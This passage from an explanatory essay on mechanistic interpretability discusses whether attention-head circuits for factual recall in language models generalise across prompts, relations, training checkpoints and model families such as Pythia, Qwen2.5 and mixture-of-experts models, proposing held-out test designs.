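A set of components can also work on every prompt because the model relies on it for nearly everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were highly consistent within most tasks, but ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the components the circuits shared were mostly MLP layers, and the few attention heads among them had general-purpose roles. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent. So a test on new fact prompts should be paired with a test on tasks that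 don't involve recall, where the heads should matter much less.

### Widening the prompts or narrowing the name

If a claim is broader than its evidence, researchers can test more kinds of prompt or narrow the claim. Testing more prompts is more ambitious, and it can show that a result is stronger than it first appeared. For instance, the IOI heads turned out to matter even on stories where they were expected to fail. A narrow name would have been accurate before that experiment but would have understated what the heads do.

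Researchers cannot test every wording of a prompt, and searching for a circuit across many wordings at once may combine several mechanisms or favour components that the model needs for every prompt. If they keep adding heads until the set works on every prompt they try, it may include so much of the model that calling it a circuit is no longer informative.

Researchers can narrow a circuit's name immediately and without extra work. "Heads that suppress a false answer given in the prompt, in GPT-2 small" fits the results of Ortu and colleagues better than any name that mentions recall. But a name that lists every condition of the experiment gives readers little reason to care about the result.

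The narrow name is the better default, and the broader one can be treated as a prediction to test. A researcher could say, "These heads help to recall capitals in this wording, and we expect them to do so in others." The next experiment could then disprove the prediction, provided the researcher keeps the same set of heads for each new group of prompts.

### A held-out design for subjects, wordings and relations

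A researcher can test such a prediction by dividing the prompts before searching for heads. For example, the search might use 60 countries, ten wordings and one relation, a country's capital. The researcher then fixes the list of heads and tests it on four groups of new prompts.

| Countries | Wordings | Relation | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Same | Capital | The set depends on the countries in the search |
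| Same | New | Capital | The set depends on particular sentences |
| Same | Same frame, new relation word | Language, currency | The set is specific to capitals |
| New | New | Capital | The set can't handle both changes together |

The third group keeps the sentence's wording and changes only the relation, as in "The currency of France is". If the wording changed too, a failure could come from the new wording rather than the new relation. Yu and colleagues' test on CounterFact has this ambiguity. The second group should include sentences that put the country first, and the researcher should report the results for these separately.

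The ablation method also has to stay the same, but the replacement values may differ between groups of prompts. Averages from prompts about capitals would add information about cities to a prompt about currencies. The researcher should therefore decide in advance how to calculate the averages, then recalculate them for each group. Each group also needs its own random sets of heads for comparison and a copying task in a similar format.

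Before running the tests, the researcher should remove any prompt that contains its own answer, such as one asking for the capital of Luxembourg. The researcher should also report how many facts the model gets right in each group, before and after any filtering. If the model gets 90% of the capitals right but only 20% of the currencies, the heads may seem unimportant for currencies only because there is little recall to disrupt. Comparing facts of similar difficulty would help rule this out.

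Ten new wordings are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. The sample sizes uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate for worst-case tests imply that a researcher needs 59 independently chosen wordings for a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%. The researcher would also have to say what pool the wordings came from, since the calculation applies only to that pool.

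If the heads fail on a group of prompts, a new search on those prompts can help show why. If the search returns the same heads with additional connections, as it did for IOI, the list of heads still applies but the account of how they work needs revising. If it returns different heads, the original name should cover only the prompts on which the original heads passed.

If the result held in all four groups, it would support the claim that the heads recall facts about countries, for the relations and the language tested. To claim that they recall facts in general, the researcher would also have to test prompts about people, companies and works of art, and include answers longer than one token.

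## Whether the result holds in other models

Even if five heads passed all of these tests in GPT-2 small, that would establish the result in only one model, released in 2019. Llama 3.1 8B also has a head L9H8, but it shares only the label with GPT-2's L9H8. Researchers therefore have to decide what would count as the same result before they look for it in another model.

### Heads, roles, algorithms and stages

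The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, since their outputs simply add up. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that we therefore have no reason to expect L3H1 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Trott suggests comparing components by what they do, where they sit, when they appear in training, which components they interact with and which region of weight space they occupy, and considers only the first of these strictly necessary. For factual recall, these are the most useful kinds of match:

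| What carries over | What would count as a match |
|---|---|
| The same heads by number | Both lists contain the same heads, which is meaningful only for versions of one model, such as checkpoints from a single training run |
| The same roles | Each model has heads that pass the same test of behaviour (attending to the country and raising its capital above other capitals, say), and ablating them lowers the logit difference |
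| The same algorithm | The roles also feed into one another in the same way, which researchers can check with path patching |
| The same stages | The same kinds of information become available in the same order, whichever components supply them |

Agarwal found that four models resolve the relation before the subject. This shows that their stages of processing match, but not whether they have similar heads.

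Even simple heads can form in different layers when a model is retrained with a new random seed. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four small Pythia models, each trained nine times with different seeds. These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their location varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. Trott identified the heads by their attention alone, so they may not all have the same function.

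### Stable jobs, changing heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* provides the best evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that implement it change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They counted a head as a Name Mover at a given checkpoint only if it scored above 10% on a test of copying behaviour and ablating it lowered the logit difference on IOI prompts.

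They then tested whether the roles were still connected as before. They ablated the heads with one role, let the change reach the output only through the next role, and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that next role. If ablating everything causes a drop of 2 logits and ablating just those heads causes a drop of 1.2, the score is 60%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50% and stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed.

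Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task. A researcher who compared lists of heads from before and after would conclude that the circuit had changed, even though the roles in it had not.

The circuits also differed in some ways between models. The larger models' circuits have heads that detect duplicate names, but Pythia-160M's does not. Heads that lower the scores of words already in the prompt lower the correct name's score in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they lower the wrong name's score, which helps the model answer correctly. Tigges and colleagues tested one model family on four simple tasks, none of which was factual recall, and they expect that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

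Hakimi and colleagues studied recall over the course of training in OLMo-7B, whose developers released its checkpoints. They used an attribution method to trace which components contributed to recalling 160 facts at 40 points between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens, and again in the finished model. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024. Heads that contributed only to the answers of particular facts rose from 11 to 99, and this group changed the most. The set of these heads at the last of the 40 points had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.2 with the set in the finished model.

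More than two-thirds of OLMo-7B's 2.7 trillion training tokens came after that point, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds. But the change from one checkpoint to the next was also large. A head with a fact-specific role kept it only 48% of the time, compared with 95% for heads that contributed to text of all kinds. Accuracy was much more stable. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about locations by about 104 billion tokens, and on facts about people's names by about 293 billion.

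Some of the turnover may come from the method. Hakimi and colleagues count a head as active if its contribution exceeds a fixed threshold, so a small change near the threshold looks like a change of role. They found that the MLP layers changed less, but warn that a whole MLP layer is so large a unit that it tends to look general-purpose. Without interventions, we also can't tell whether new heads took over the old heads' functions, as they did in Pythia. Either way, a list of fact-specific heads for OLMo-7B should name the checkpoint.

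### One ablation against 135

*Architecture, Not Scale*, a May 2026 preprint by Sohan Venkatesh, makes the strongest claim that the choice of model matters for recall. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on 493 facts from ten domains, such as geography, science and sport. Every answer is a single token, so the correct answer to who wrote *1984* is "George".

For each model, Venkatesh kept the facts whose answers were among the model's top three predictions, then ablated heads one after another, most important first, until accuracy had fallen by 80%. One version of the test used all the facts kept for a model, and another used only those kept for all three models in its family. The first two columns of numbers below follow from the models' published sizes.

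| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads | Ablations, own facts | Ablations, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 144 | 135 (91 facts) | 135 (84 facts) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 384 | 36 (265) | 50 (84) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4 (357) | 93 (84) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 1 (267) | 1 (230) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 1 (299) | 1 (230) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 1 (330) | 1 (230) |

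Venkatesh concludes that the design of the attention mechanism affects how concentrated a circuit is more than the size of the model does. An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from the current token with a key at each position, and what it reads from a position is a value. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. With $h$ query heads and $n_{\text{kv}}$ key-value heads in a layer, query head $i$ uses key-value head

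$$\left\lfloor \frac{i}{r} \right\rfloor,\qquad r=\frac{h}{n_{\text{kv}}}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, $r$ is 12/2 = 6, so query heads 0 to 5 share one key-value head and heads 6 to 11 share the other. In the other two Qwen models, $r$ is 7.

Removing one key-value head in Qwen therefore silences six or seven query heads, so one ablation in Qwen corresponds to six or seven in Pythia. On shared facts, the middle-sized Pythia model needed 50 ablations and the middle-sized Qwen model needed 1, which counts as 6 after this adjustment. The difference is still large. For the two largest models, each tested on its own facts, the adjustment reverses the order, with Pythia-6.9B losing 80% of its accuracy after four heads were removed and Qwen2.5-7B after seven. Pythia-160M needed ablations of 135 of its 144 heads, a set that is hard to call a circuit.

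Venkatesh also reports that Qwen's important heads stay the same from one set of facts to the other, while Pythia's change. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, the top head is in layer 4 for the first set and layer 16 for the second. But the two sets are much more alike for Qwen. The shared facts make up 70% to 86% of the facts each Qwen model could recall, compared with 24% for Pythia-6.9B and 32% for Pythia-1.4B. They make up 92% for Pythia-160M, whose count also didn't change.

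The families also received different prompts. Pythia completed plain sentences, while Qwen was prompted in a question-and-answer format. In the replication by Dotsinski and colleagues, changing a prompt into a question had a large effect, so the prompt format could explain some of the difference between the families.

Venkatesh reports inconsistent results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table lists one ablation, and the text says that all three Qwen models need exactly one, but two sentences later it gives eight for this model. This affects Venkatesh's claim of a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, above which recall depends on a single bottleneck. If one is correct, the smallest model also has a single bottleneck, and only its location changes with size. Either way, it would be hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one with only three model sizes.

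### A bottleneck for recall or for everything

In the two larger Qwen models, the bottleneck is in layer 0, the first layer. Ablating it reduced accuracy by 97% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 93% in Qwen2.5-7B. In the text, Venkatesh attributes these figures to ablating a single key-value head, but in the table, to ablating all the heads in layer 0. Both models clearly depend on this part to recall facts, but whether it is a circuit for recall depends on what else it is necessary for.

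Venkatesh's results on IOI suggest that the models use this part of layer 0 for more than recall. In both models, the heads with the largest effect on IOI are also in layer 0, and by the sharing rule above, they use the same key-value head as the top head for facts. IOI requires only copying, so a part that both IOI and recall depend on may well do something more basic, such as preparing each token for the layers above.

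Other work on these model families makes this more likely. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes "universal heads" in Llama and Qwen models, typically in the first or second layer. Removing these heads severely damages many abilities at once, which the paper attributes to their role in computations that general language understanding requires.

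In Venkatesh's controls, ablating a random head from the middle layers did no damage on IOI, and ablating any other layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved accuracy on facts. These results rule out that zeroing any part of the model would have the same effect. They don't test specificity, because the controls come from later layers and the paper doesn't include a task that should survive the ablation. GQA also limits matched controls, since layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B has only two key-value heads, which leaves one other to compare.

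Ablating the top head on IOI left Qwen2.5-1.5B with a logit for the wrong name about 1 higher than for the correct one. We might expect general damage to leave the two about equal, so this is some evidence of a more specific effect. But a damaged model that gave the most recent name a higher logit would produce the same result.

Venkatesh's broader point may still hold despite these objections. A shared key-value head is a bottleneck, and if recent models concentrate their computations in fewer places, they may be easier to study than their size suggests. Bair and colleagues give this some independent support. In Llama and Qwen models, zeroing as few as five heads cut performance on the ability under test, such as mathematics, by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated tasks. They did not study abilities that rely only on factual knowledge. They also found that keeping only the chosen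 heads gave poor results, so they say the heads are not a self-contained circuit.

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods, and that isolating the effect of GQA would require matched models with and without it.

### Where recall happens in different families

A larger comparison suggests that GQA can't fully explain where recall takes place. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts per model. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token helped most. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. Llama also uses GQA, so GQA alone doesn't produce Qwen's pattern. The number of heads, the size of the MLP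 layers and the size of the vocabulary didn't predict it either.

A second experiment gave a different picture. The researchers restored the full state at the subject but held the most influential attention or MLP layers at their corrupted values. These are the shares of the restored effect that disappeared:

| Model | Attention held corrupted | MLP held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
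| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, all four models depend mainly on MLP layers, and Qwen depends less on attention than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues argue that the method fails to suppress attention because information can bypass the corrupted layers. They adapted Geva and colleagues' test, zeroing five consecutive layers at a time and counting the subject-related words that remained readable at the subject's position. In this test, zeroing early attention layers substantially reduced the count in Qwen.

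The results are compatible if early attention and MLP layers work in sequence. In Pythia-2.8b, Nanda and colleagues found that heads in the first two layers assemble an athlete's name and that MLP layers then look up the sport. If Qwen does something similar, restoring clean attention outputs would help because they feed the lookup, and corrupting the MLP layers would break the lookup. But assembling names can't be all that Qwen's early attention does, because Choe and colleagues saw the same pattern with single-token subjects.

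Results also vary within model families. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large, and in Llama-3.2-3B zeroing it caused a clear drop, although restoring it had shown little effect. Even for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Choe and colleagues found attention's effect concentrated in the fourth layer, whereas Venkatesh found that ablating any layer except the first improved accuracy. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, since Choe and colleagues intervened only at the subject's last token, but together the results support little more than the claim that early attention matters in Qwen.

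The DeepSeek models in this study are existing Qwen and Llama models trained further on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The versions built on Qwen mostly recall facts like Qwen, and the version built on Llama recalls them like Llama. Whatever causes the difference between Qwen and Llama was therefore already in the base models and survived the additional training.

### When the MLP layer is a set of experts

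Many recent models replace each MLP layer with a mixture of experts (MoE), a set of smaller MLPs from which a router selects a few for each token. Different tokens therefore use different weights in the same layer, which changes what it means to include an MLP layer in a circuit.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested whether they could trace recall to single experts. They added noise to the subject of CounterFact prompts and restored the output of one MoE layer at the last token. They used 128 prompts to choose the layer and the expert, and 128 others to test them.

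In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model that uses eight of 128 experts per layer for each token, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. Restoring only the contribution of expert 69 raised it by 0.46, 51% as much, while the other active experts averaged about 0.06. The effect disappeared when the restored values came from a different fact, so the expert's output depends on the fact. But restoring that output never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

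The older Mixtral-8x7B uses two of eight experts per layer. Restoring its layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the most promising expert contributed only 0.10, less than the other active experts did. The pair the router selected still beat random pairs by 0.30. The claim that one expert matters for this fact therefore fairly describes part of what happens in Qwen3 but is wrong for Mixtral. Lu and colleagues present these as two case studies because the models differ in too many ways to explain why the results differ.

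Their interventions apply only at the last token and leave the attention heads alone, so they don't show how an MoE model enriches the subject or which heads carry the attribute. Heads in MoE models can also affect recall by influencing which experts process a token, a mechanism that Pythia and GPT-2 lack. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that suppressing one attention head in a Qwen MoE model cut the router's average probability for the top four experts by 54%. The mean reciprocal rank, which measures how high the right answer ranks among the predictions, fell by 29%. Ablating such a head may damage recall even if the head carries neither the subject nor the attribute, so researchers who ablate heads in MoE models should check whether the router's choices have changed.

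### What a second model adds

A study of one model can describe that model accurately and show that a transformer can learn such a mechanism. The evidence a second model adds depends on how it differs from the first.

| Second model | What usually stays the same | What agreement makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Another training run with a different seed | Architecture, size and data | The result is an accident of the starting weights |
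| Another size from the same family | Data, tokenizer and most of the design | The result is peculiar to one size |
| A model from another family | Little beyond the general transformer design | The result comes from one developer's data or design |

It is easy to test whether a result holds in another size of the same model, because the same code and prompts usually work. Feldhus and colleagues looked for circuits that grade texts in five models. On one of their tasks, restoring just five edges recovered nearly all of the grading signal in Gemma-3-27B, but the same method recovered almost none of it in Gemma-3-12B. If they had studied only the larger model, it would have seemed reasonable to describe the result as a grading circuit in Gemma-3 generally.

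Agreement between model families is better evidence that a result holds widely than agreement within one family, because models in the same family may share a quirk of their training data. Three sizes of Pythia and three of Qwen2.5 are therefore closer to two independent cases than to six. Disagreement between families is harder to interpret than disagreement within one, because so many things differ at once, so comparing seeds and sizes within a family is a better way to find out why a result varies.

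To test whether the five heads in GPT-2 small have counterparts in a second model, a researcher would have to write down the tests for each role, including the thresholds, before applying them to every head in the new model. Picking the most similar-looking heads afterwards would almost guarantee a match, because a model with a thousand heads will usually contain some that attend to the country. Both models should receive the same prompts, limited to those that both complete correctly. The ablations should also remove comparable units, so if a model uses grouped-query attention (GQA), the results should cover query heads as well as key-value heads.

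If the new model has heads that extract capitals but different components feed into them, the heads' role has carried over but the algorithm hasn't. If the model names the capital without such heads, but still adds information to its representation of the country before the answer appears at the last token, only the order of the stages has carried over.
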